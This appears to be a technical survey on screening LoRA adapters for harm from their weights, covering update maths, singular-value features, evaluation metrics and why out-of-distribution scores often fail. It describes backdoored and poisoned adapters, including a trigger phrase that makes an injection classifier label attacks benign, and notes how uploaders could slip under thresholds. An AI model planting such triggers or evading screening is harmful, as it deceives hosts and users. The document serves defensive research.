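# Out-of-distribution scoring of merged model weights as a signal of adapter harm: methods and known reliability problems

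## Adapters, merged weights and the measures used to judge a score

An adapter is a small file of weight changes that specialises a trained AI model, for example to answer in a company's house style or to draw a particular cartoon character. People share adapters on public websites, and some adapters make a model harmful. Out-of-distribution (OOD) scoring is one way to look for harmful adapters. It gives each new model a score that should rise with the model's distance from a reference population of normal models. The score measures how unusual a model is, so experiments are needed to find out whether the unusual models are also the harmful ones.

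### Fine-tuning, LoRA and merging

A neural network is a stack of layers, and much of a layer's computation consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a table of numbers, the weight matrix W, to get Wx. Training sets the entries of W. Fine-tuning trains a finished model, the base model, further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. This produces a slightly different matrix W′, and the difference ΔW = W′ − W is the weight update. Full fine-tuning can change every entry, so each specialised version is as large as the original. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, each version takes up 350 gigabytes.

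Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a much cheaper form, low-rank adaptation. Training leaves W alone and adjusts two thin matrices instead. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number such as 4 or 16. The update is

ΔW = (α/r)BA

where α is a constant, fixed before training, that sets the strength of the change. B starts at zero, so the model begins as an exact copy of the base. The saving is large. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3's layers, holds about 151 million numbers, while the two rank-4 factors for it hold 98,304. When Hu and colleagues adapted two of the matrices in each of GPT-3's attention layers, the file to be stored shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and across several models the results matched or beat those of full fine-tuning.

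Merging adds the update to the base weights, giving W′ = W + ΔW. For example, a layer with three inputs and three outputs might have r = 1 and α = 2, so that α/r = 2. (*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) used r = 8 and α = 16, which gives the same factor.) If B is the column (0.3, 0, 0.4) and A is the row (2, 1, 2), the first entry of BA is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the first entry of ΔW is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The other entries are calculated the same way.

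| | W | ΔW | W′ = W + ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 1.2, 0.6, 1.2 | 2.2, 0.6, 3.2 |
| Row 2 | 0, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 1 |
| Row 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 1.6, 0.8, 1.6 | 3.6, 1.8, 1.6 |

The merged matrix has the same shape as the original, and the model runs at the same speed. Anyone who has the base weights can subtract them from the merged weights to recover the update. A user can also keep the adapter separate and add its contribution while the model runs. The output is the same either way, because W′x = Wx + ΔWx, so leaving a harmful adapter unmerged does not make it safer. Users can also add several updates to one base model.

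Comparisons of adapters usually start from the product BA, because different pairs of B and A can give the same product. For example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves BA unchanged. Some researchers, including Paul, compute the update as BA without the factor α/r. This is harmless when every adapter has the same α and r, as Paul's did, but in a mixed collection it distorts the relative sizes of the updates.

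### What singular value decomposition shows about an update

A weight update for a real layer is a table of millions of numbers, and reading it entry by entry is hopeless. Singular value decomposition rewrites the table as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has a direction v in the layer's input (the right singular vector), a direction u in its output (the left singular vector) and a strength σ (the singular value). The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. When an input points along v₁, the update adds a multiple of u₁ to the output. The first piece adds nothing if the input is at right angles to v₁. A LoRA update of rank r has at most r pieces with non-zero strength.

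The update in the table has only one, with strength 3, input direction (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and output direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The input (1, 1, 0) partly lines up with the input direction, and the update adds (1.8, 0, 2.4) to the output. For the input (1, −2, 0) it adds zero, so the base model's layer and the merged one give the same output, although their weights differ.

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. Here the norm is 3. If training had produced a second piece of strength 1, the norm would be √10, or about 3.16, and the leading piece would still account for nine tenths of the squared norm.

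Real updates seem to concentrate in this way. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 from the same base model and found that their leading directions overlapped substantially, while the remaining directions mostly did not. They took the remainder to be largely random noise from training. They also compared a rank-4 update with the matrix it modified, in the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers. The base matrix had a norm of 61.95 overall but only 0.32 along the update's directions. The update had a norm of 6.91, so it amplified those directions by a factor of about 21. By these figures, merging would raise the norm of the whole matrix only from 61.95 to about 62.3, so a measure of total size would barely change even though the update is very large in the few directions where it acts.

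Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found that the leading singular vectors of ΔW correspond to behaviours that the model acquired in fine-tuning. They used these vectors to identify what publicly released chat models had been trained to emphasise, including mathematical problem solving, emoji use and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For image models, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, give an idealised account of why singular vectors should reflect what an adapter teaches. An adapter that teaches a model one subject needs a cue that switches the change on and a direction that it then adds to the model's internal state. With a single cue and a single subject, the right singular vector is the cue and the left one is the direction added for the subject. Rescaling the adapter changes neither. Actual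 training is messier, and the account holds only to the extent that one component dominates the update.

### Why hosts want to screen adapters before anyone runs them

Checking adapters by merging each one, running the model and inspecting its outputs quickly becomes impractical for a company that hosts other people's uploads, because each adapter would need its own set of prompts and a human or automated judge. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, puts the number of adapters on public hubs such as Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands, and notes that users often merge and deploy them after no more than a quick sanity check. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, cite a similar number of new adapters trained in a single month at CivitAI, a site for image models.

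Hosts could instead rely on uploaders' descriptions of their files. Africa and colleagues collected the descriptions of 63,288 image adapters and found that they were often incomplete. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that many adapters labelled as safe for work are in fact specialised for adult content. Uploaders also control the descriptions, and those with something to hide have a reason to make them misleading.

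The output test is not available for child sexual abuse material, because trying to generate it is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's purpose and whether or not the attempt succeeds. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such images, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Testing for other categories is lawful, but reviewing hate speech or non-consensual intimate images is a psychological burden, and few people have the expertise to judge an answer about biological weapons.

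All this favours a check that needs only the adapter and the base model. It does not establish that such a check works.

### Three kinds of harm

"Harmful" has had three different meanings in the experiments, and a score that does well on one may be useless on another.

Suriyakumar and colleagues define harmful specialisation by how an adapter was trained. An adapter counts as positive if its maker fine-tuned it directly on data from a prohibited content category. Their experiments concern image generators, and the categories are adult sexual content and child sexual abuse material. The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes harmful abilities that arise when a user combines individually harmless adapters. It also does not specify which categories a host should prohibit, since a site may allow sexual content involving adults but prohibit any that involves minors.

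Harmful compliance is a behavioural measure, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Paul tested models on 330 requests in 11 categories from HEx-PHI, a published test set, so a model that fulfils 33 of them scores 0.10. Paul's ordinary adapters, trained on preferred answers from a public dataset, averaged 0.112, so the sign of harm is a rise above that level. The score also depends on the judge. Paul used Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, which rated nearly all the output of one group of adapters as unsafe. That output was meaningless repetition, and a second judge, GPT-4o, found nothing harmful in it.

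A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, give the example of an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever it meets the string "cf". Lelle built a more damaging backdoor into an adapter that labels prompts as benign or as injection attacks, which are attempts to slip unauthorised instructions to a model. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary training examples. Each poisoned example was an attack that began with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and was labelled "benign". On test prompts without the phrase, the adapter was right 95.7% of the time, the same as an adapter trained without the poison, so a host who tested it on ordinary prompts would have found nothing wrong. When the phrase was placed in front of the attacks,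 the adapter labelled all 60 of them benign.

The three can occur separately. An adapter specialised for prohibited images may need no trigger and may have an honest description. A backdoored language model can refuse all 330 requests in a compliance test that does not include its trigger. The hidden behaviour need not involve prohibited content, as the "HACKED" example shows. The three can also occur together, as when an image adapter produces a prohibited subject only after a secret word.

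### How to judge a score

Suppose a score ranks eight adapters already known to be harmful or harmless. The three harmful ones score 9, 7 and 4, and the five harmless ones score 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1. To act on the score, a host has to choose a threshold. If the host flags every adapter that scores above 6, it catches two of the three harmful ones (a true positive rate of 0.67) and wrongly flags one of the five harmless ones (a false positive rate of 0.20). Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches all three harmful adapters but doubles the false positive rate to 0.40.

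The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Equivalently, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The eight adapters make 15 such pairs. The harmful adapter with a score of 9 scores higher than all five harmless ones, the one with a score of 7 scores higher than four, and the one with a score of 4 scores higher than three. That makes 12 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80.

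An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. When Africa and colleagues randomly shuffled their adapters' labels to check their method, the AUROC fell to 0.50, as expected. Paul obtained 0.00 from a classifier trained on adapters made in one way and tested on adapters made in another. The classifier detected a real difference between the adapters but ranked them in the wrong order, which in practice is worse than guessing.

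The AUROC can take only a few values when the test set is small. One of Paul's comparisons gave 0.83 on five test adapters, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 1.00. Five adapters split three against two make only six pairs with one adapter from each group. A score of 0.83 means five of those pairs were in the right order, and one more would have raised it to 1.00.

AUROC needs a yes-or-no label, so when harm comes in degrees, as harmful compliance does, researchers use a rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ. It compares two orderings and ignores the sizes of the gaps. A ρ of 1 means the orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean the two measures have no consistent tendency to rise or fall together. If four adapters have OOD scores of 2, 5, 6 and 9 and harmful compliance of 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.60, the orders differ only in the middle two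 adapters, and ρ is 0.8. In a test on harmless images of faces, Africa and colleagues trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces and found a ρ of 0.94 between the share of child faces and their detector's estimate that the subject was a child.

Across 24 adapters, Paul found a ρ of 0.72 between a weight-based score and harmful compliance. But the scores clustered near 0.001 and 0.999, and Paul says the correlation mostly reflects which cluster an adapter belongs to. The correlation is much weaker evidence that, within the upper cluster, a higher score means a more harmful model.

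## What it means for a merged model to be out of distribution

"Out of distribution" has a fairly clear meaning when it describes an input. An input is out of distribution for a classifier if it comes from a different source than the classifier's training examples. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the photo, but classifiers tend to pick a category they know, often with high confidence.

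For merged models the phrase can express three different claims, and each has its own kind of score.

| Score | Object | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | One prompt or image | The model's training data |
| Weight score | The weights of an adapter or merged model | The weights of a reference population |
| Response score | The merged model's responses to some set of inputs | The base model's responses to the same inputs |

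The scores can disagree. If someone asks a medical model for a cake recipe, the input score should be high even though the model has not changed. Lelle's backdoored adapter answered trigger-free prompts as accurately as a clean one, so a response score on those prompts would probably not distinguish the two, however much their weights differed.

### An input score built from an adapter

In *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024) used an adapter's own matrices to score inputs, so the score is easy to mistake for a check on the adapter. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a language model, on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The adapter had rank 16 and changed two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers.

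When the model reads a question, each A matrix multiplies the layer's input x to give Ax, a list of 16 numbers. B then turns this list into a change in the layer's output. Salimbeni and colleagues stopped at Ax. They averaged it over all the words and word fragments in the question and joined the lists from all the layers into one long list, the question's LoRA embedding. They then measured how far the embedding lay from those of the fine-tuning questions, using the Mahalanobis distance:

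MD(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new embedding, μ is the average embedding of the fine-tuning questions, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A question that differs from the average by 5 in only the first number scores 5²/1² = 25. If it differs by 5 in only the second, it scores 5²/10² = 0.25, because differences of that size are common there.

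The method worked well on subjects far from the fine-tuning data, separating computer science questions from the medical ones with an AUROC of 0.996 and law questions with 0.994. It did less well on subjects close to that data, with 0.814 for clinical knowledge and 0.733 for anatomy. The same distance computed from the model's last layer did much worse on those two subjects, with 0.428 and 0.312, both below chance.

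These results all come from testing one harmless adapter on many questions, so they are not evidence about which adapters are harmful. With a harmful adapter, harmful requests could even score lower than harmless ones. If someone fine-tuned a model to write phishing emails, a request for a phishing email would resemble the fine-tuning data and score low, while a request for a cake recipe would score high. A host would also struggle to compute the score for an uploaded adapter, because μ and Σ come from the fine-tuning data, which uploaders don't have to share.

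Input scores can still help to detect harmful requests if someone chooses the normal data for that purpose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, measured how far a request lay from a collection of ordinary requests for help, in order to reject harmful requests without relying on examples of them. Such detectors also have problems, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these have no simple fix. But this use of input scores assumes that the model is trustworthy and that any harmful intent comes from the person making the request.

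In a second experiment, Salimbeni and colleagues kept the medical questions fixed and changed the model. They treated the model after 500 training steps as the original and tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could distinguish its embeddings from those of later versions. This is close to a response score, with an earlier version in place of the base model. The LoRA embeddings were much more sensitive to the updates than those from the last layer, which took about 1,000 further steps to exceed an AUROC of 0.8. They suggest using the method to warn customers when a supplier changes a model. But the method detects any kind of change, and the change in this experiment was just more training on medical exam questions.

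### Who decides which weights are normal

A model's weights can be called usual or unusual only in comparison with other models. A food classifier has a training set of photographs, so a new photograph can be compared with those. Training produces only one set of weights, so someone has to collect other models to compare it with. Yang and colleagues make the same point about anomaly detection in general, where someone has to define "normal" in advance. For example, if normal means hotdogs, then steaks and cats are both anomalies.

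*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) gives an example of a distribution of weights. The researchers generated pictures of about 65,000 synthetic people and trained a rank-1 adapter, a list of about 100,000 numbers, on each person. They found the directions in which these lists varied most and fitted a normal distribution along each one. Each new adapter they sampled from these distributions produced a realistic new person who looked the same from picture to picture. In this population, an in-distribution adapter is one that generates a single realistic person.

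The researchers found similar structure among adapters for dog breeds and for car types. An adapter for poodles would presumably be an outlier among adapters for people, and an adapter for a person would be an outlier among adapters for dogs, for reasons unrelated to harm.

A host could instead use uploaded adapters as the reference population. In Africa and colleagues' survey of uploaded image adapters, 68.7% of those with a known base model were for the FLUX family and only 4.0% were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model. Updates for different base models generally have different shapes, so the host would need a separate population for each base model, and some of these would be small. A more basic problem is that harmful adapters can be common among uploads. On a site with thousands of adapters for adult content, another one would look normal.

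A curated population avoids this problem but may not resemble real uploads. Africa and colleagues trained 957 harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, including 300 for faces, 300 for groups of related species and only 10 for types of land cover. All had rank 8, 16 or 32. In their survey, about a third of the uploads with a readable rank had a different one, so a rank-sensitive score would rate many ordinary files as out of distribution. Paul used an even narrower population, comparing adapters with the average of a few healthy ones made from the same dataset with the same training method.

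Zhong and Raghunathan compared each fine-tuned model with its own base model, so they needed no population. This is a sensible way to find out what fine-tuning changed, but it is too strict as a test of normality, since any adapter that has an effect makes the merged model differ from its base.

Whether an adapter counts as out of distribution can depend on the population it is compared with. Suppose an adapter's update has a Frobenius norm of 3. Among adapters trained briefly on a few examples, the average norm might be 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the update is four standard deviations above average. Among adapters trained for longer, the average might be 4 with a standard deviation of 1, so the same update is one standard deviation below average.

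### Why closeness in weights is not closeness in behaviour

Even with a well-chosen population, a weight score is useful only if models behave similarly when their weights are similar and differently when their weights differ, and neither is guaranteed.

Adapter files provide the simplest counterexample, since multiplying B by a number and dividing A by the same number leaves BA unchanged. In the small example from the previous section, B is the column (0.3, 0, 0.4) and A is the row (2, 1, 2). With a factor of 10, they become (3, 0, 4) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.2). The original and rescaled files produce identical merged models, but as lists of six numbers they are 5.2 units apart, farther than the original is from a file of zeros (3.0 units).

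Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, point out that replacing B and A with BG and G⁻¹A, for any invertible r × r matrix G, also leaves the update unchanged. They tested how much this matters by training classifiers to recognise facial attributes from adapters for an image model. Three classifiers that read the raw entries of A and B had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61. When Han and colleagues first converted each adapter to a form that depends only on BA, the AUROC was 0.90.

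Measures of an adapter's parts can also be misleading. Lelle's candidate features for detecting backdoors included the asymmetry between A and B, which anyone can alter by rescaling. A rank-r adapter is a sum of r column-and-row pairs, and the same BA can be split into pairs in many ways. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, which pair matters most depends on this arbitrary choice of split. Deleting one pair can change BA by as little as its smallest singular value or by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the split.

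Computing the score from BA solves this problem, but updates that really are different can still lead to nearly the same behaviour. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared 50 models for a task in number theory. Their weights were very different, but pairs of models agreed on 99.2% of test questions on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%.

Changing very few weights can also badly damage a model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a single weight of Mistral-7B to zero, and its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about chance. A rank-1 adapter could make this change, because a matrix with one non-zero entry has rank 1. Size alone does not reveal which weights matter this much. In five other models, zeroing two of the largest weights made almost no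 difference. One of those models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had larger top weights than OLMo-1B, which collapsed when the researchers zeroed two weights that earlier work had identified from the model's activity. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such extreme cases by accident.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a formula for less extreme ones. If Δθ is a small change to all the model's weights, written as one long list, then the resulting loss of some desired behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, is approximately

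½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. It records how strongly the probabilities of the model's responses react to a change in each direction. Suppose there are only two directions, with sensitivities of 100 and 0.01. A step of 0.1 in the sensitive direction costs ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. A step of 1 in the other direction costs ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005. The second step is ten times as long and does a hundredth of the damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about refusals: the damage depends both on how sensitive the most sensitive directions are and on how far fine-tuning moves the weights along them.

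A natural next step is to weight the score by this sensitivity. Springer and colleagues tried this on two small language models and seven fine-tuning datasets. With full fine-tuning, the weighted score was high for an openly harmful dataset and for collections of bad medical and risky financial advice, and lower for ordinary datasets, although it missed one collection that looked harmless but made the models more harmful. With LoRA, the case most relevant to adapter screening, the score had no clear relationship to harm. They suspect that LoRA adds new leading directions to the weights, so that sensitivities measured on the base model no longer apply.

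An older result suggests that the mismatch between distance in weights and distance in outputs is widespread. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) tracked both distances during training and found no consistent positive correlation between them. From one pass through the training data to the next, larger changes in the weights mostly went with smaller changes in the outputs.

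Response scores avoid much of this because they measure behaviour more directly. But they depend on the choice of inputs, and an adapter is supposed to change the model's responses. For example, an adapter that makes a model answer in a company's house style should score high on almost any set of prompts.

### Four premises between a score and a judgement of harm

To get from "this adapter has a high score" to "this adapter is probably harmful", and from a low score to "this adapter is probably safe", a host has to assume four things:

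1. Harm leaves a trace in the weights or responses.
2. The score measures that trace.
3. High scores go with harm, and low scores go with its absence.
4. The threshold that worked on known adapters also works on new ones.

Suppose a host's reference population consists of adapters for portraits and cartoon characters, and the host flags any upload with a higher weight score than 99% of them. A botanist uploads a harmless adapter that draws pollen grains as they appear under an electron microscope. Someone else uploads an adapter they trained on intimate images of a real person without that person's consent, using popular software with its default settings. The pollen adapter scores far above the threshold, and the abusive one scores close to the average.

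The first premise probably holds for the abusive adapter, because training on those images changed its weights, and Africa and colleagues have shown that weights can reveal an adapter's subject. The premise is less certain for other harms. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, every dataset made the models more harmful, even harmless datasets such as school mathematics problems, so a harmful adapter's training data may contain no harmful content for its weights to reflect. When harm arises only from combining two adapters, neither file might contain a trace of it.

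The abusive adapter goes undetected because the second premise fails. Suriyakumar and colleagues distinguish three things that a detector might pick up: the training recipe (rank, learning rate and so on), the peculiarities of the particular images, and the type of content. The host only wants to know the type of content, but a general distance adds all three together. The abusive adapter has an ordinary recipe and, like the portraits, its subject is a person, so most of its total is small. It may differ from the portraits only modestly and in a few directions, which the score gives no special weight. The pollen adapter differs from the portraits in many directions, and all of them count towards its score.

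Both halves of the third premise fail here, since the harmless pollen adapter has a high score and the abusive adapter does not. The premise may hold better in real collections, though in tests on harmless stand-ins, Africa and colleagues found that a novelty score easily picked out adapters for textures (AUROC 0.96) but did no better than chance on adapters for the age of human subjects (0.49).

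How much this matters depends on how the host uses the score. A host who uses it only to decide which uploads to review first can rely on a weaker version of the premise, that harm is more common among high scores than among low ones. The botanist then waits a little longer for approval. A host who releases low-scoring uploads without review relies on the other half of the premise, that harm is rare among low scores, and would release the abusive adapter.

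The host could lower the pollen adapter's score by adding scientific images to the reference population, but this would not raise the abusive adapter's score. To raise it, the host needs to know which directions are associated with abuse, and would usually learn this by training on labelled examples of abusive adapters or lawful substitutes. The result would be a supervised detector, not an OOD score. The host would also have to decide what counts as harmful. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that "capability is not an intrinsic property of a LoRA in isolation", because the answer depends on how people will use the adapter and what the host will allow.

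The fourth premise could fail even if the pollen adapter had never arrived and every abusive adapter so far had scored above the threshold. If the popular software doubled its default learning rate, its users' updates might grow, and ordinary portrait adapters could start to exceed a threshold that the host had set on last year's files. An abusive uploader could also stay below the threshold by training more gently. A new training method can cause a worse error, as it did when Paul's classifier ranked adapters from an unfamiliar method in the wrong order.

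## Scores computed from the weights

A weight score starts from the update ΔW. A host with the adapter file can compute ΔW from B and A, but a host with only a merged model must recover it first.

### Recovering the update from merged weights

In exact arithmetic, subtracting the base weights W from the merged weights W′ recovers the adapter's update to each layer. For a LoRA adapter, this difference equals (α/r)BA, as *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) points out. Subtraction does not recover the specific B and A that the uploader trained, but most weight scores do not need them.

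The host has to subtract the weights of the model that the adapter was merged into. If an uploader merges an adapter into Realistic Vision, a community version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the host subtracts the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, the difference contains both the adapter's update and Realistic Vision's changes to the original. Those changes may be far larger than the update.

If the base is unknown, the host can decompose the merged weights themselves. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this with their method for detecting prompts that trigger behaviour learned in fine-tuning. It worked perfectly on some models and was close to random on others. The poor results may occur because the leading singular vectors of a merged matrix mostly describe the base. In the GPT-3 layer that Hu and colleagues measured, the base matrix had nine times the norm of the update. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space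 Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, cites work by Horwitz and colleagues that recovered a model's original weights from several LoRA fine-tunes of it, but a host may have only one fine-tune to work from.

Rounding is a subtler problem, because developers often store large models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) explains that the neighbours of a weight w in this format are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away, so rounding erases any change smaller than |w|/512. For a weight of 1.5, the next value up is about 1.5078. Adding 0.003 gives a result that rounds back to 1.5, so the host recovers a change of zero, while adding 0.005 gives one that rounds up, so the host recovers about 0.0078.

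In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) merged an adapter into two published versions of Nemotron-3.5, a language model with 120 billion weights. One version was in BF16 and the other in a mix of 8-bit and 4-bit formats. They then compared the change that survived the merge with the trained update. The cosine in the table is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

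| Storage format | Share of the update's norm that survived | Cosine with the trained update |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 34% | 0.24 to 0.28 |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 8% to 12% | 0.11 to 0.14 |
| NVFP4 (4 bits) | 0% | None, because no weight changed |

A cosine of 0.26 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, so even in BF16 the recovered update points in a very different direction from the trained one. Only 2.6% of the entries changed. Whether an entry changes depends on the size of its update relative to the base weight, and that ratio has little to do with how much the update matters.

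This adapter was deliberately tiny, with a norm less than one ten-thousandth of the base weights' norm. The GPT-3 update was far larger relative to its base, so rounding should damage it much less. Size also mattered within Sandha and colleagues' training run, where 7% of the norm survived rounding after 5 steps and 38% after 158.

In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) studied a larger update, a stage of preference training that changed the weights of OLMo-2-1B by slightly less than a thousandth of their norm. Because the weights were stored in BF16, 48% of the entries did not change. But when Shiromani repeated the training at higher precision and then rounded the result, the rounding changed the update's effect on the model's outputs, measured relative to the effect of a random change of the same size, by only 3%.

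Merging can erase most of an adapter's effect. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) describes merging small updates into gpt-oss-120B, a model with 4-bit weights, by choosing the storable weights closest to the exact sum. These were nearly always the original weights. On a news classification test, the merged model scored 75.6%, which was 1.6 points above the base model and 16.8 points below the unmerged adapter.

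Users run the rounded weights, so the difference the host gets by subtraction still describes the merged model accurately. Comparing that difference with a reference population computed from adapter files causes problems, however, because the same adapter can score differently as a file and after merging. Rounding each entry separately also breaks the low-rank structure, so a rank-8 update generally gains many small extra singular values, which shift several of the features described below. For a fair comparison, the host would have to merge and round the reference adapters in the same way.

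### Singular values from a small matrix

A host that has B and A can avoid building ΔW at all. However large the layer, a 4 × 4 matrix is enough to find the singular values of a rank-4 update. Han and colleagues, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and Rane all use the same method:

1. Factor B into Q_B R_B. The columns of Q_B have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and R_B is an r × r matrix. This is a QR decomposition.
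2. Factor Aᵀ into Q_A R_A in the same way.
3. Substitute both into the formula for the update, which gives ΔW = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ, where M = (α/r) R_B R_Aᵀ has only r rows and r columns.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition of M. Its singular values are those of ΔW. Multiplying its left singular vectors by Q_B, and its right ones by Q_A, gives the singular vectors of ΔW.

The method is exact because multiplying by Q_B or Q_A preserves lengths and angles, so all the stretching happens in M.

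In the small example from the first section, B was the column (0.3, 0, 0.4), A was the row (2, 1, 2) and α/r was 2. B has length 0.5, so Q_B is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and R_B is 0.5. A has length 3, so Q_A is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and R_A is 3, so M is the single number 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, which matches the strength found earlier.

Han and colleagues found that decomposing the full matrix took 73 milliseconds, while the QR route took 0.8 milliseconds and gave singular values that differed by only a few parts per million. This speedup matters to a host with hundreds of thousands of files, each of which may adapt dozens of matrices. The result depends only on the product BA, so rescaling B and A without changing their product does not affect it.

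### Size, shape and direction

Most weight features describe an update's size, its direction or its shape, which is how evenly its strength is spread over the singular values. The table compares two rank-4 updates: a concentrated update with singular values (4, 1, 1, 1) and an even update with singular values (2.18, 2.18, 2.18, 2.18).

| Feature | Formula | Concentrated | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
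| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 4 | 2.18 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| Effective rank | exp(entropy) | 3.17 | 4 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.19 | 4 |

A score based only on the Frobenius norm would be the same for both updates, although one has a single dominant effect and the other has four equal ones. Effective rank and stable rank both estimate how many pieces matter, but they can differ widely. Stable rank squares the singular values, so the three weak pieces of the concentrated update barely affect it, while effective rank gives them considerable weight. Paul also defines concentration with squared singular values, so it equals 1 divided by the stable rank.

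Unlike the other shape features, kurtosis describes the individual entries of ΔW. It is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme entries push it much higher. Two 4 × 4 updates can both have singular values (4, 0, 0, 0) even though one changes a single entry by 4 and the other changes all 16 entries by +1 or −1 in a chequerboard pattern. Their kurtosis values are 14.1 and 1, respectively. A change to a single weight, like the one that ruined Mistral-7B's accuracy, would have a very high kurtosis. However, the host has to build the full matrix to compute it.

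The size of an update depends heavily on how the adapter was trained. In Paul's experiments, the norm of almost every matrix's update rose steadily with the number of training steps. Paul also compared adapters trained to prefer the more harmful of two answers with adapters trained to prefer the less helpful one. In a pilot with six adapters, shape features separated the two groups perfectly, while size features had an AUROC of 0.275. Size also depends on layer width, so Lelle divides the norm by the square root of the number of entries to make large and small matrices comparable.

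Multiplying the whole update by a constant does not change its shape features, but they depend on its rank. The entropy of a rank-4 update cannot exceed 1.39, while that of a rank-16 update can reach 2.77.

Rane ran into this problem when trying to identify what kind of data an adapter had learned from. The main experiment used 36 rank-16 adapters trained on 18 datasets in five domains, such as medicine and computer code. Rane summarised each adapter in 48 numbers describing the norms, their distribution across layers and the average pattern of singular values. A classifier then predicted the domain of adapters from a dataset it had not trained on. It was right 42% of the time, against 20% for chance, but the more cautious of Rane's two confidence intervals ran from 19% to 64%. When Rane tested the classifier on five rank-64 adapters, one from each domain, it labelled all five as medical.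 Rane suspects the features did poorly because they leave out the singular vectors.

Direction features supply that missing information. The simplest is u₁, the leading left singular vector of the weight update. Africa and colleagues compute it for 16 matrices in the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 through which the prompt influences the image. They align the signs of the vectors, because reversing both u₁ and v₁ leaves the update unchanged, and then join the vectors into one list of 12,480 numbers. For the larger SDXL model, the list has 83,200 numbers.

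They chose the left vector, u₁, because it describes what the adapter adds rather than the cue that switches it on, and their comparison of features supports the choice. u₁ separated seven harmless subject categories with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.959 for the singular values, 0.850 for the Frobenius norms and 0.822 for the right vector. The singular values came surprisingly close to u₁, so they carried much of the same information on this task.

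How far anyone can trust u₁ depends on the gap between the two largest singular values. Africa and colleagues prove that if someone disturbs an update by a matrix whose largest singular value is ε, the sine of the angle through which u₁ turns is at most

ε / (g − ε)

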